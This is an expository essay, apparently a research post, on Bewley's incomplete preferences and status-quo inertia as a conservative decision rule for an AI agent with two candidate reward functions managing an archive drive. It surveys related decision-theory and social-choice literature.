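Bewley started from Anscombe and Aumann's version of expected utility theory, in which an option gives a lottery over prizes in each possible state of the world, and removed the completeness axiom. Chambers and Melkonyan (2018), in *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets*, state the remaining axioms for options that pay an income in each state:

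- Irreflexivity: no option is better than itself.
- Transitivity: if p is better than q, and q is better than r, then p is better than r.
- Continuity: if p is better than q, so is any option close enough to p.
- Monotonicity: adding income in some states, and removing it in none, makes an option better.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into p and q, in the same proportion, preserves their ranking.

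It follows that there is a set of probability distributions such that p is better than q exactly when p has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If the set has only one member, the ranking is complete and the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem has the same form, with a set of utility functions in place of the set of probability distributions.

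None of the five axioms refers to a status quo. An agent could satisfy them all and, when in doubt, stay put, try something new or toss a coin. If X and D are unranked, the agent's preferences give it no more reason to keep D than to switch to X, so inertia needs its own defence. A summary of the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), describes the paper's central problem as making the inertia assumption precise and defending its rationality, and reports that Bewley gives three versions of the assumption.

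One defence of inertia is that it prevents inconsistent decisions. *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000) points out that someone without complete preferences can make a series of inconsistent choices. In the archive, an agent that moves freely between unranked options could switch its plan from Z to X and then from X to D, which scores lower than Z under both rewards. If it treats its current plan as the status quo, it never leaves Z. Chambers and Melkonyan cite a proof by Michael Mandler that inertia prevents such inconsistency in simple choice environments.

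Dana and Riedel (2012), in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, ask instead why anyone would trade what they have for something they cannot compare with it. But someone who keeps D when X is on offer has also chosen an option they cannot compare with the alternative, so the argument needs a further reason to favour the status quo. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, suggests familiarity, since people may worry less about making a mistake with an option they know. In the archive example, a better reason is that leaving the drive alone destroys nothing, though this would not be true of every default.

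### The rule applied to the archive

Chambers and Melkonyan write Bewley's theory of choice as a single rule. Given a menu and a default, the agent keeps the default unless it prefers something on the menu to it. If it does, it chooses an option that it prefers to the default and to which it prefers nothing else on the menu. The rule combines two of Bewley's assumptions, inertia and a maximality assumption that matches Walley's.

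Starting from D, the archive agent rejects X because it loses 6 under R2, and Y because it loses 6 under R1. Z gains 1 under both, so the agent indexes the drafts and removes the exact duplicates. If Z were not available, the agent would leave the drive alone, whereas maximality without inertia would permit D, X and Y. If deletion (X) were the default, the agent would stay with it because no option scores higher under both rewards. None of these results depends on the rewards' units or zero points.

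Inertia is harder to combine with E-admissibility. On the full menu, E-admissibility permits only X and Y, but inertia permits a move only to Z, so no option passes both tests. The agent would have to apply inertia first and then look for E-admissible options among the improvements, leaving only Z.

The answer also changes if the agent can randomise, because a fair coin toss between X and Y beats both D and Z. The agent would toss the coin and delete the drafts half the time. Once the coin has selected deletion, deletion no longer passes the test against D, so the agent must be able to commit beforehand to following the result.

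### Several improvements at once

Suppose the agent gains a fifth option, W, which compresses the old drafts into one file that people can still search, though more slowly. W is worth 4 under R1 and 0.5 under R2. Both W and Z are unanimous improvements on D, but they are incomparable with each other, and Bewley's rule permits either.

An agent could choose between them by their smallest gain over the default, by the sum of their gains, or by the product. These methods respond differently when someone multiplies R2 by 10:

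| Method | Z, original units | W, original units | Z, R2 × 10 | W, R2 × 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Smallest gain over D | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum of gains | 2 | 4.5 | 11 | 9 |
| Product of gains | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Z ranks above W by smallest gain in the original units but below it in the new ones, and the reverse is true for the sum of the gains. Using either measure requires someone to fix a common scale for the rewards. W has the higher product of gains in both sets of units, because changing a reward's units multiplies every option's product by the same number. John Nash used this product in 1950 to choose among agreements that leave both sides of a bargain better off. Using it requires no common scale, but it builds in a view about fairness that the developers may not share.

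Dana and Riedel use the smallest gain over the status quo to prove that markets with inertia have an equilibrium. They remark that the smallest ratio of new to old expected utility would also work. With rewards, this ratio doesn't depend on units but does depend on zero points, and it is undefined when the default is worth 0. Adding a constant to every option's value under a reward can therefore change which option wins. If this makes D worth 20 under both rewards, Z wins, with a smallest ratio of 1.05 to W's 1.025. If it makes D worth 20 under R1 and 5 under R2, W wins, with a smallest ratio of 1.1 to Z's 1.05.

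An arbitrary scale does less harm here than when the agent adds up rewards across the whole menu. The agent may take the less useful improvement, but it can't delete the drafts because X has already been ruled out.

### Deriving incompleteness from status quo bias

Bewley assumes incomplete preferences and adds inertia. Other economists have started from the observation that people favour what they already have and looked for preferences that would explain it. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, build such a theory from choices alone, with standard choice theory as a special case. As Ortoleva describes their result, the chooser leaves the status quo only for an option that is better on every one of several utility functions inferred from the choices. These utilities play the same role as the archive's candidate rewards.

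Ortoleva does the same for uncertain beliefs, deriving incompleteness from complete preference rankings, one for each possible status quo and one for choices without a status quo. His main axiom about the status quo is that if someone prefers option A to option B when A is not the status quo, they strictly prefer A to B when it is. Together with versions of continuity, monotonicity and independence, this implies that the person acts as if they had a set of probability distributions and left the status quo only for an option that is better under all of them.

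The same axioms also restrict the choice among several improvements, which Bewley's theory leaves open. Ortoleva requires that the status quo not affect the ranking of two options that both beat it. Someone whose default is pet food should choose between a French and an Italian restaurant as if the pet food were not there. The person then ranks improvements by a formula whose value rises with the expected utility under each distribution in the set. Under a stronger independence axiom, the formula is expected utility under one distribution from inside the set. Under weaker axioms that allow aversion to uncertainty, it is the lowest expected utility over a smaller set of distributions.

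This requirement rules out ranking improvements by their smallest gain. If the default were worth (0.9, 0) instead of (0, 0), both Z and W would still be improvements, but Z's smallest gain would drop to 0.1 and W would rank above Z. Ortoleva's formulas avoid this dependence on the default, but applying either his single distribution or his worst case to rewards would require putting the rewards on a common scale.

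Bewley's route gives a designer a rule that the agent can follow once it has its candidate rewards. Ortoleva's shows what an observer could infer from an agent that sticks to its default, though such an agent need not contain an explicit list of candidates.

### Stricter and looser tests

Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2024), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, study a more conservative test. A new option f replaces the status quo g only if

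min over p in C of E_p[u(f)] > max over p in D of E_p[u(g)],

where C and D are sets of probability distributions that share at least one member (this D has nothing to do with the archive's default). The worst case for the new option must beat the best case for the old one. If g is an established medical treatment and f is a new one, a cautious doctor can enlarge C to hold the new treatment to a higher standard.

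When C and D are the same set, this is the comparison behind interval dominance, and it can reject an option that is better in every state. Suppose the status quo pays 1 in one state and 3 in another, and the first state has a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. The status quo's expected value lies between 1.4 and 2. An alternative that pays 1.2 and 3.2 pays 0.2 more in both states, so Bewley's chooser switches. But the alternative's lowest expected value, 1.6, is below the status quo's highest, 2, so the twofold chooser stays. If the status quo pays 2 in both states, the two tests agree.

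Echenique and colleagues intend this to model people who know roughly what an option can lead to but do not reason through the states one by one. They prove that a twofold preference respects state-by-state dominance only when it reduces to ordinary expected utility. For candidate rewards, the test's result depends on each reward's zero point, a weakness it shares with interval dominance.

Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, relax Bewley's unanimity requirement with "generalised Bewley preferences". The chooser has several sets of distributions, like a committee of experts who are each unsure of the probabilities. One option counts as at least as good as another if it has at least as high an expected utility under every distribution in at least one set. With a single set, this is Bewley's unanimity rule. If each set contains only one distribution,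 a single distribution is enough to justify a choice, which gives the "justifiable" preferences that Lehrer and Teper introduced in 2011.

Justifiable preferences are complete but not transitive. In the archive, D is justifiably as good as X because R2 ranks D higher, and X is justifiably as good as Z because R1 ranks X higher, but neither reward supports D over Z. Bewley's unanimity, by contrast, is transitive but incomplete.

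Nakamura and Yanagita pair the original test with its mirror image, which a ranking passes if every set contains at least one distribution in favour of it. They show that completeness amounts to accepting a ranking that passes either test. A weak form of transitivity, which stops an uncertain option from reversing the ranking of two certain ones, amounts to requiring both. A chooser who wants both properties must average the margins from the two tests. For rewards, applying either test requires only knowing which option scores higher, but averaging the margins requires the rewards to share a common scale.

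A different generalisation gives distributions partial influence. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) uses José Faro's "variational" Bewley preferences, in which a function assigns each distribution a number from zero to infinity. Distributions assigned zero count fully, those assigned infinity are ignored, and those in between count partially. The resulting preferences are transitive only when the function assigns every distribution either zero or infinity, which gives Bewley's original theory.

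### When the agent must choose without a default

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) keeps unanimity but uses a second ranking, rather than inertia, to choose between options that unanimity leaves unranked. A choice is objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. The objective ranking is Bewley's unanimity over a set of distributions. The subjective ranking compares options by their lowest expected utility over the same set, so it ranks every pair.

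Two conditions connect the rankings. Consistency requires the subjective ranking to preserve every comparison in the objective one. Caution requires her to favour a certain option over an uncertain one when she cannot show that the uncertain one is at least as good. An uncertain option is then worth its lowest expected utility, since that is the largest sure amount it matches under every distribution.

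*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) discusses the combination in terms of experts who must all agree and a precautionary principle that applies when they do not. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) treats inertia as an alternative to completing the preferences in this way.

Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the difference with the law. A criminal court convicts only if the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and otherwise defaults to "not guilty". A civil court has no obvious default, since it must find for one party or the other, so it needs a complete ranking even if it can defend that ranking less firmly. The archive agent is like a criminal court as long as it can leave the drive alone. If the drive were full and the agent had to choose between X and Y, inertia would not help.

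The caution condition has no clear counterpart for candidate rewards. An outcome that is certain has the same value under every distribution, but no option has a fixed value across candidate rewards, because their units and zero points are arbitrary. The worst-case rule needs a common scale for the rewards instead of the default that inertia needs. If X were the default, inertia would keep it, but the worst-case rule in the original units would replace it with Z.

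### What inertia does to markets

Suppose an asset pays $1 if an event happens, and a trader thinks the event's probability is between 0.3 and 0.6. If the trader cares only about expected gains, buying is a unanimous improvement below 30 cents, and selling is a unanimous improvement above 60 cents. At any price in between, the trader keeps their current position. If everyone in the market has the same beliefs, nobody trades at these prices, so each price is an equilibrium.

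Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, show that this indeterminacy is general. With Bewley preferences, equilibrium prices and allocations can take a range of values whatever people own at the start, and under some conditions people do not trade certain assets. The results still vary continuously with the underlying conditions, so a little uncertainty doesn't overturn the standard model's predictions.

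Dana and Riedel extend the analysis to many periods, in an economy where individual incomes vary but the total does not. Ordinary expected-utility theory predicts that people with shared beliefs will insure one another fully. With inertia, full insurance is still an equilibrium when uncertainty is low. When uncertainty exceeds a threshold, full insurance is no longer an equilibrium, and there are equilibria in which people insure against known risks but not against uncertain events. This happens because each person's set of distributions now includes a very optimistic one, under which the uncertain income is worth more than the insurance, and one such distribution is enough to block the trade.

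Inertia narrows the range of possible outcomes but does not determine a single one. Dana and Riedel find infinitely many equilibria near full insurance even when uncertainty is low. They require a trade to be strictly better than the status quo, whereas Rigotti and Shannon accept one that is only weakly better.

Chambers and Melkonyan show that the absence of trade depends on where the status quo comes from. In most market models, each person starts with a fixed endowment. Chambers and Melkonyan instead consider farmers with identical land and preferences, who can each choose whether to prepare for drought. Incomplete preferences may leave the two plans unranked, so identical farmers can end up with different harvests in a dry year. Each farmer's plan then fixes the rate at which they can swap income in dry years for income in wet ones. If these rates differ, farmers can gain by betting with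 one another, even though they would have refused to bet if the same harvests had been fixed endowments.

### Experiments that separate inertia from indifference

Experimenters can offer a small bonus for switching, as in Thornley's envelopes. Someone who is merely indifferent between the status quo and the alternative should then switch.

Sautua (2016), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Diversification*, had 49 participants in the ambiguous condition choose a colour and one of two bags, each holding ten red and blue balls in unknown proportions. They would win $10 if a ball drawn from their bag matched their colour. They could then keep their bag or switch to the other for a 10-cent bonus. In the risky condition, 51 participants made the same decision about two dice that each gave a 50 per cent chance of winning $10.

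Bewley's theory predicts that everyone will switch dice, since the other die offers the same chance of winning plus 10 cents. But it allows people to keep their bag, because someone who thinks that each bag's chance of winning could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent might lose $2 in expected winnings by switching, far more than the bonus. Sautua found more inertia with the bags than with the dice, as the theory predicts, but also substantial inertia with the dice. An earlier experiment, reported in *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?* (Sautua, 2017), found that fear of regret was as important a cause of inertia as indecision due to unknown probabilities.

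Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, report a result that is harder to reconcile with Bewley's inertia. Their 143 participants first chose between a gamble paying $10 or $4 and a series of alternatives, with neither option marked as the status quo. They then received the gamble as their own and faced the same choices again. Four versions of the experiment varied whether the probabilities were known for the gamble and for the alternatives.

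| Gamble they owned | Alternative | Increase in choosing the owned gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 4 points, not statistically significant |
| Known | Unknown | 12 points |
| Unknown | Known | 10 points |
| Unknown | Unknown | 1 point, not statistically significant |

Incomplete preferences should produce inertia whenever unknown probabilities make the options hard to compare, including when both options have them. Maltz and Romagnoli found inertia only when one of the two options had unknown probabilities, and suggest that people may cling to the status quo when the alternative is of a different kind. Sautua's participants showed inertia when choosing between two equally ambiguous bags, so the experiments disagree on the case that matters most for the theory. Their measures also differ, since Sautua counts people who turn down a bonus, while Maltz and Romagnoli measure how much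 more often people choose a gamble once they own it.

Other experiments look for incomplete preferences without relying on a status quo. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) reports that about half of its subjects behaved consistently with variational Bewley preferences, and that mistakes could not explain the pattern. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) estimated people's preferences from their choices between gambles, and paid them according to the estimates. Their method could distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference, and they found that 39 per cent of people expressed incomplete preferences. The figure stayed about the same when people were certain of their beliefs or had objective probabilities, so they attribute most of the incompleteness to imprecise tastes. This incompleteness is closer to the archive agent's conflict between rewards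 than to the uncertain probabilities Bewley had in mind.

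## Do these rules mean acting only when every candidate approves?

Only inertia requires every candidate to approve, and only if "approve" means "prefer the act to the default". E-admissibility and maximality can permit an act that all but one of the candidates rank below doing nothing. The table shows what each rule requires of an option and which options it permits in the archive, with and without the compromise Z.

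| Rule | Condition for permitting an option | From {D, X, Y, Z} | From {D, X, Y} |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | Some candidate ranks it at least as high as every rival | X, Y | X, Y |
| Maximality | For every rival, some candidate ranks it at least as high as that rival | X, Y, Z | D, X, Y |
| Inertia, with D as the default | Every candidate ranks it above D; if nothing passes, the agent keeps D | Z | D |

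All three conditions contain the word "every", but it refers to candidates only in the last row and to rival options in the other two. Maximality gives each candidate a kind of veto over removing an option from the list. One dissenting candidate is therefore enough to keep deletion permitted, whereas under inertia it is enough to stop the agent from deleting anything.

### Three meanings of approval

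Approval by a candidate can mean that it ranks the act highest on the menu, ranks it above the default, or gives it a value above some fixed threshold. Requiring approval from every candidate produces a different rule in each case.

If approval means ranking top, nothing in the archive has approval from both candidates, because X is top under R1 and Y is top under R2. An agent that required approval from both would pass over Z and leave the drive alone. It would act only where both candidates had the same top option despite their disagreement, as in the training archives. E-admissibility uses this meaning of approval but requires it from only one candidate.

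If approving an act means ranking it above D, both candidates approve Z. Inertia uses this meaning. This test only compares the act with the default, so a poor act can pass when the default is worse.

A threshold rule instead accepts an act if it is good enough in itself. With a threshold of 0 under both rewards, D and Z pass while X and Y fail. But learned rewards have no natural zero point, and adding 20 to every R1 value would let Y pass. A designer could avoid this by setting each candidate's threshold at the value it assigns to D, which turns the test into a comparison with the default that also accepts ties. If the developers instead label certain outcomes unacceptable, the default can fail the test.

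### Why the permissive rules are not conservative

Suppose the agent can only delete the drafts, restore every version or leave the drive alone (D). E-admissibility forbids D, because it is not the best option under either reward or any mixture of them. The rule therefore permits only deleting and restoring, each of which is a loss of 6 under one candidate. When Z is available, E-admissibility excludes that too, although Z is the only single act that scores higher than D under both candidates.

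This doesn't depend much on the numbers. On a long menu, nearly every candidate will rank some act above doing nothing (D), so D will rarely be top under any candidate, and E-admissibility will usually forbid it. Maximality is milder, since it permits D unless a single option beats D under every candidate. But it also permits X and Y, and gives the agent no reason to favour D over them.

Adding candidates also has opposite effects on the permissive rules and inertia. It can expand the set of options the permissive rules allow but never remove any, and it can never create a new unanimous improvement, which inertia requires before any change. Troffaes analyses six bets that show the effect on the permissive rules. If the chance of heads is exactly 50 per cent, option 3 has the highest expected gain, 2.5, and both rules allow only that option. If the chance could be anywhere from 28 to 70 per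 cent, E-admissibility permits three bets and maximality four.

Suppose the agent's default is option 5, which is worth 2.35 whatever happens. If the chance of heads is 50 per cent, inertia lets the agent switch to option 3. With the wider range, the agent stays with option 5, because option 3 is worth only 2.28 if the chance of heads is 28 per cent. Becoming less sure of its objective can therefore give an agent more options under the permissive rules and fewer under inertia.

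### When the rules reduce to unanimity

The permissive rules do amount to unanimity when the menu contains only the default D and one other act, *a*, and the agent takes D whenever the rule permits it. Both rules permit D unless every candidate ranks *a* higher, so the agent does *a* only if every candidate prefers it, just as under inertia.

The result depends on the agent's habit of taking D. If the agent instead took the act whenever the rule permitted it, one candidate's support would be enough.

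It also depends on there being only one act. E-admissibility excludes D from {D, X, Y}, so a habit of taking D whenever the rule permits it doesn't help. Maximality keeps D on that menu but removes it from the full one, because Z, a harmless improvement on D, beats it under both rewards. The agent must then choose among X, Y and Z, which leaves it free to delete the drafts.

Bewley's rule avoids this by requiring that the chosen option itself, not just another option on the menu, be better than the default. A designer could get the same protection from either permissive rule by testing each act separately against D and discarding every act that leaves D permitted, which in the archive leaves only Z.

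### A committee whose members hold vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. The example agent prefers pizza with pepperoni, mushrooms or both to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings to either alone. If it has only pepperoni or only mushrooms, it won't swap one for the other.

Two members are enough to produce this behaviour. One gives a pizza 1 if it has pepperoni and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for mushrooms. Plain cheese then scores (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both toppings (1, 1). Each member approves any change that doesn't lower their own score, so the committee will move from plain cheese to pepperoni, and from pepperoni to both, but never from pepperoni to mushroom.

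Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. Each member's utility is one dimension of a space in which one option is preferred to another exactly when it is higher on every dimension. The smallest number of dimensions that works is called the order dimension, and it is finite whenever the number of options is finite. The archive has an order dimension of two, and R1 and R2 can serve as the two members.

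In the model, a missing preference counts as a preference for staying put, which builds in inertia. Its test is slightly looser than the one used for the archive, since the committee would approve an act worth (1, 0). Because the construction starts from preferences, the committee's members need not correspond to separate parts of the agent.

One reader of *Why Subagents?* tried some variations and commented that the agent's behavior seemed to depend entirely on the requirement of unanimous agreement. In one variation, a member that doesn't get its own topping can retaliate by having the other topping removed. The members want the same things as before, but the agent now ends up with plain cheese or both toppings, wherever it starts. Someone replied, agreeing that the behavior depends mostly on how the members interact, and added that some structures behave like unanimous committees without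 looking like them, such as markets, where each trader can refuse a trade that affects their own goods.

Knowing that an agent has candidate rewards R1 and R2 doesn't tell us how cautious it will be either. If the agent may choose either candidate's favourite, it can delete or restore everything, as under E-admissibility. If either candidate can block a departure from D, the agent behaves as under inertia. *Why Not Subagents?* proposes that members could also agree in advance not to use some of their vetoes.

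### A coin toss that both candidates approve

Wentworth's committee chooses between definite outcomes, and the post leaves uncertainty as an open problem. Unanimous approval is less reassuring when the options are gambles.

The fair coin toss between deleting the drafts and restoring every version is an example. It is worth (2, 2), so both candidates rank it above D. But however the coin lands, the agent will do something that one candidate ranks well below leaving the drive alone.

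*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) discusses a very similar case. A consumer wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. They don't prefer giving up two oranges for four apples to keeping what they have, nor giving up two apples for four oranges. A fair lottery between the two trades yields an average gain of one apple and one orange, which they would certainly like.

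Lederman proposes an axiom called Negative Dominance, under which one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. By this axiom, the consumer should not prefer this lottery, because they will end up with one of the two trades and prefer neither to their current holdings.

The axiom conflicts with independence, one of the assumptions behind Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's unanimity theorem. Lederman's proof works roughly as follows:

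1. Start with equal chances of gaining four apples, losing four apples, gaining four oranges and losing four oranges. A consumer who is neutral about risks involving one fruit at a time should be indifferent between this lottery and no change.
2. Add four oranges to the outcome that loses four apples, and four apples to the outcome that loses four oranges. The lottery is now better than no change.
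3. Group the outcomes in pairs. The two that gain four oranges average out to a loss of two apples and a gain of four oranges. The two that gain four apples average out to the reverse.

The consumer must therefore prefer a fair lottery between those two trades to no change. Independence allows each step inside a larger lottery. Unanimity over expected values satisfies independence, so an agent that uses this unanimity rule must accept gambles like the archive's coin toss.

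Lederman shows that one can instead keep Negative Dominance and weaken independence. The motivation is that averaging discards information about which gains and losses occur together. A coin toss between outcomes worth (10, 10) and (−6, −6) also averages to (2, 2), but each of its outcomes is either a gain under both candidates or a loss under both.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject Negative Dominance using the example of a job offer with a choice of two pay packages. The plain package offers $160,000 a year and 35 days of vacation. The mystery package is equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. It averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and vacation linearly would presumably prefer the plain package. They might do so even if they couldn't rank the plain package against either of the mystery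 package's possible outcomes. Negative Dominance would forbid this seemingly sensible preference.

Francis and Gustafsson also challenge the idea that an agent should defer to the preferences it would have after learning the result. Suppose someone can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. Even if this person knows they would prefer one of the bets to not betting once they learned how the coin landed, it can still be irrational for them to bet.

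Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, consider two people whose possible lives, as an artist and as a banker, are incomparable. In one lottery, a coin flip determines which of them becomes the artist and which the banker. In another, either both become artists with slightly better lives or both become bankers, again depending on a coin flip. Each person has better prospects in the second lottery, but none of its outcomes is better overall than any outcome of the first. Tarsney and colleagues use this conflict to argue against incomparability. They think the most natural response for anyone who still accepts incomparability is to give up Negative Dominance, especially if they take incomparability to mean that there is no fact about which of several complete rankings is correct.

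A similar argument supports the archive's coin toss as a hedge if the developers meant either R1 or R2, because the toss has a higher expected value than doing nothing whichever they meant. The argument is weaker if R1 and R2 represent two values that people hold at once, because the toss is then certain to harm one of them.

Approval of the toss also depends on the size of the possible losses. If restoring everything were worth −11 under R1 instead of −6, the toss would be worth −0.5 and would no longer be a unanimous improvement, even though R1 would still rank X, D and Y in the same order. In an unfamiliar situation, a learned reward may get the order of outcomes right and still be badly wrong about the size of a loss.

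### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that agreement alone doesn't show that a choice is good for a group. He calls unanimity "spurious" when people share a preference but have different reasons for it.

In Mongin's example, everyone in a small, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group wants the old way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to bring in enough people and products to make that happen. The other wants to preserve it and expects the bridge only to make life a little more convenient. Mongin concludes that their agreement gives an outside organisation no reason to fund the bridge.

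Candidate rewards can agree in the same way if each comes with its own estimate of the facts. In the harsher version of the archive case, X is worth (6, −10) and Y is worth (−10, 6). Suppose the agent could hand the drive to an outside service that will either delete the drafts or restore every version. If R1 comes with a 90 per cent estimate that the service will delete and R2 with a 90 per cent estimate that it will restore, handing over the drive is worth 4.4 under both rewards. But no single estimate makes it a gain under both, because it is a gain under R1 only if the chance of deletion is above 62.5 per cent, and under R2 only if that chance is below 37.5 per cent.

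Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of subjective probability, two people who assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders will agree spuriously in infinitely many cases.

Unanimity can be spurious even when everyone agrees about the facts. In a second version of the story, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. One group welcomes only the first effect and the other only the second, but both think the bridge is worth having on balance. Mongin still denies that their agreement settles whether to build it. By this standard, the agreement on the archive's coin toss is spurious too, because R1 favours the toss for the chance of deletion and R2 for the chance of restoration.

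But agreement on Z is also spurious in this sense. Z scores higher under R1 because it removes duplicates, and under R2 because it indexes the drafts. An agent that ignored every such agreement would lose the archive's most sensible option. Mongin writes about an observer who must base a decision on other people's reasons. But if the archive agent is trying to serve whichever reward the developers meant, the difference in reasons doesn't matter, because Z is an improvement either way. Conflicting beliefs are more worrying, since at least one group in the first bridge story is wrong about what will happen.

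### Which agreements should count

Mongin considers counting a shared preference only when people agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind it. This would exclude the bridge, but it can still lead to a false conclusion. Suppose an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Both then say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball, so an observer who hears them both knows that the total is two. Each person reasoned correctly from what they knew, but their shared conclusion is wrong. Mongin proves that, under standard assumptions, the restricted principle would commit the observer to accepting that conclusion.

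Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use the example of two men who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. Both prefer to fight, but only because their beliefs conflict. Gilboa et al. propose respecting agreement only about lotteries, meaning acts whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. This excludes the duel but not a fair coin toss, so it would still count both candidates' approval of the toss in the archive.

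The condition also implies that society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones. An agent that fully adopted this result would combine its candidate rewards into one and no longer have incomplete preferences. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds the objection that people may agree about probabilities only because they have different private information, a problem that Mongin and Pivato call "complementary ignorance".

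Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, require only that a single belief could justify everyone's preference, even if nobody holds it. The duel fails this test because the two men can't both have more than a five-in-six chance of winning. Handing the harsher archive to the outside service fails for the same reason, while the original coin toss passes. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, later argued that the test might be too narrow for people without precise probabilities.

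Unanimous refusals can also be spurious. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) describe two politicians, Ann and Bob, who compare a reform with a status quo worth 0 to each of them. In one state of the world the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the other these values are swapped. Both put the probability of the first state between 20 and 80 per cent. Neither can conclude that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because Ann expects to gain 10 if the probability is 80 per cent and Bob expects to gain 10 if it is 20 per cent. Yet their average utility from the reform is −20 in either state.

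Kurata and Nakamura prove that always respecting such shared refusals would, in most cases, force society to adopt one person's tastes and ignore everyone else's. E-admissibility without mixtures goes wrong in a similar way in the harsher archive. X ranks above D under R1, and Y ranks above D under R2, so the rule forbids D, leaving the drive alone. But a coin toss between X and Y, the two acts it permits, would be worth −2 under both rewards.

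Danan and colleagues introduced a restriction in 2016 that suits the archive better, and Kurata and Nakamura adapt it to refusals. Under it, an agreement counts only when people's tastes don't conflict over the outcomes involved. Both candidates rank the outcome of Z above that of D, so their approval of Z counts, but they rank the outcomes of X and Y in opposite orders, so their approval of the coin toss does not. The agent gives up the toss's expected gain but avoids relying on badly estimated losses to justify deleting the drafts.

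The restriction still lets the agent take ordinary risks. Suppose indexing has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the drive, an outcome worth −20 under both rewards. Z is then worth 0.79 under each. The candidates agree that successful indexing is better than doing nothing and that corruption is worse, so their approval still counts. A rule against any act that could turn out worse than D would forbid Z, along with most other useful work.

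But the answer can depend on how finely the designer describes the outcomes. Mongin notes a related criticism, that what decision theory treats as a final consequence is really a bundle of further uncertain ones. Successful indexing might sometimes add many index files, an outcome worse than D under R1 but better than D under R2. If the designer lists this outcome separately, the candidates' tastes conflict and their approval of Z no longer counts.

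## The default action: what it must be and what a bad one permits

Inertia rules out any act that some candidate reward ranks below the default, so its protection is only as good as the default. Suppose a faulty backup program is flooding the archive's drive with copies. If the agent leaves the drive alone (D), people will struggle to find anything, so D is now worth (−8, −8) instead of (0, 0). Every other option stops the program first and keeps its old value. Deleting the drafts (X), worth (10, −6), is now better than D under both rewards, as are restoring every version (Y) and indexing the drafts (Z).

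The table shows what inertia permits with this default and with four others.

| Default | Value under R1 and R2 | What inertia permits |
|---|---|---|
| D, leaving the drive alone | (0, 0) | Z |
| X, deleting the drafts | (10, −6) | X |
| Y, restoring every version | (−6, 10) | Y |
| D, with the faulty backup program | (−8, −8) | X, Y or Z |
| D, with a failing search index | (0, −7) | X or Z |

Deletion passes the test whenever the default is worth less than 10 under R1 and less than −6 under R2. The default therefore only has to be bad under R2, the reward that would otherwise have blocked deletion.

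Bewley's rule permits both deletion and Z. Permitting deletion would be reasonable if the only alternative were a flooded drive, but Z is available too, so how the agent chooses among improvements now matters much more. When D was harmless, a poor choice of units could only lead the agent to take the worse of two improvements. Over a default of (−8, −8), X gains (18, 2), Y gains (2, 18) and Z gains (9, 9), so an agent that picks the option with the largest smallest gain takes Z. If R2 is multiplied by 10, X gains (18, 20) and Z gains (9, 90), and the same agent takes X, deleting the drafts. An agent that picks the largest product of gains takes Z in both cases, by 81 to 36 in the original units.

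### Four requirements

For inertia to work as a safeguard, the default has to be:

- Always available. The agent must be able to take it at any moment, including halfway through something else.
- Well defined in new situations. Candidate rewards disagree mainly in unfamiliar situations, so a default that covers only familiar ones is missing when the agent needs it.
- Tolerable under every candidate. If it isn't, the test either lets harmful acts through, as with the flooded drive, or keeps the agent doing something harmful, as when deletion is the default.
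- Outside the agent's control. An agent that can make its default worse can get almost any act past the test.

An agent can break the last requirement unintentionally. Suppose indexing starts by unpacking the drive's compressed folders, and a half-unpacked drive is worth (−8, −8). The agent starts on Z because it is better under both rewards. Halfway through, stopping would leave the drive half-unpacked, so deletion now passes the test. One precaution is to compare whole plans with the default before the agent starts, and hold the agent to the plan that passed.

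### What "doing nothing" means

"Do nothing" seems the obvious default, but it can mean several things. Researchers who try to stop agents causing side effects have had to choose between them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a task reward minus a penalty,

r(s, a) − β · d(new state; baseline state),

where d measures how far the new state is from a baseline and β sets how much this matters. Inertia has no β, because an act either beats the default under every candidate or fails. But both methods need to settle what the agent's acts are compared with.

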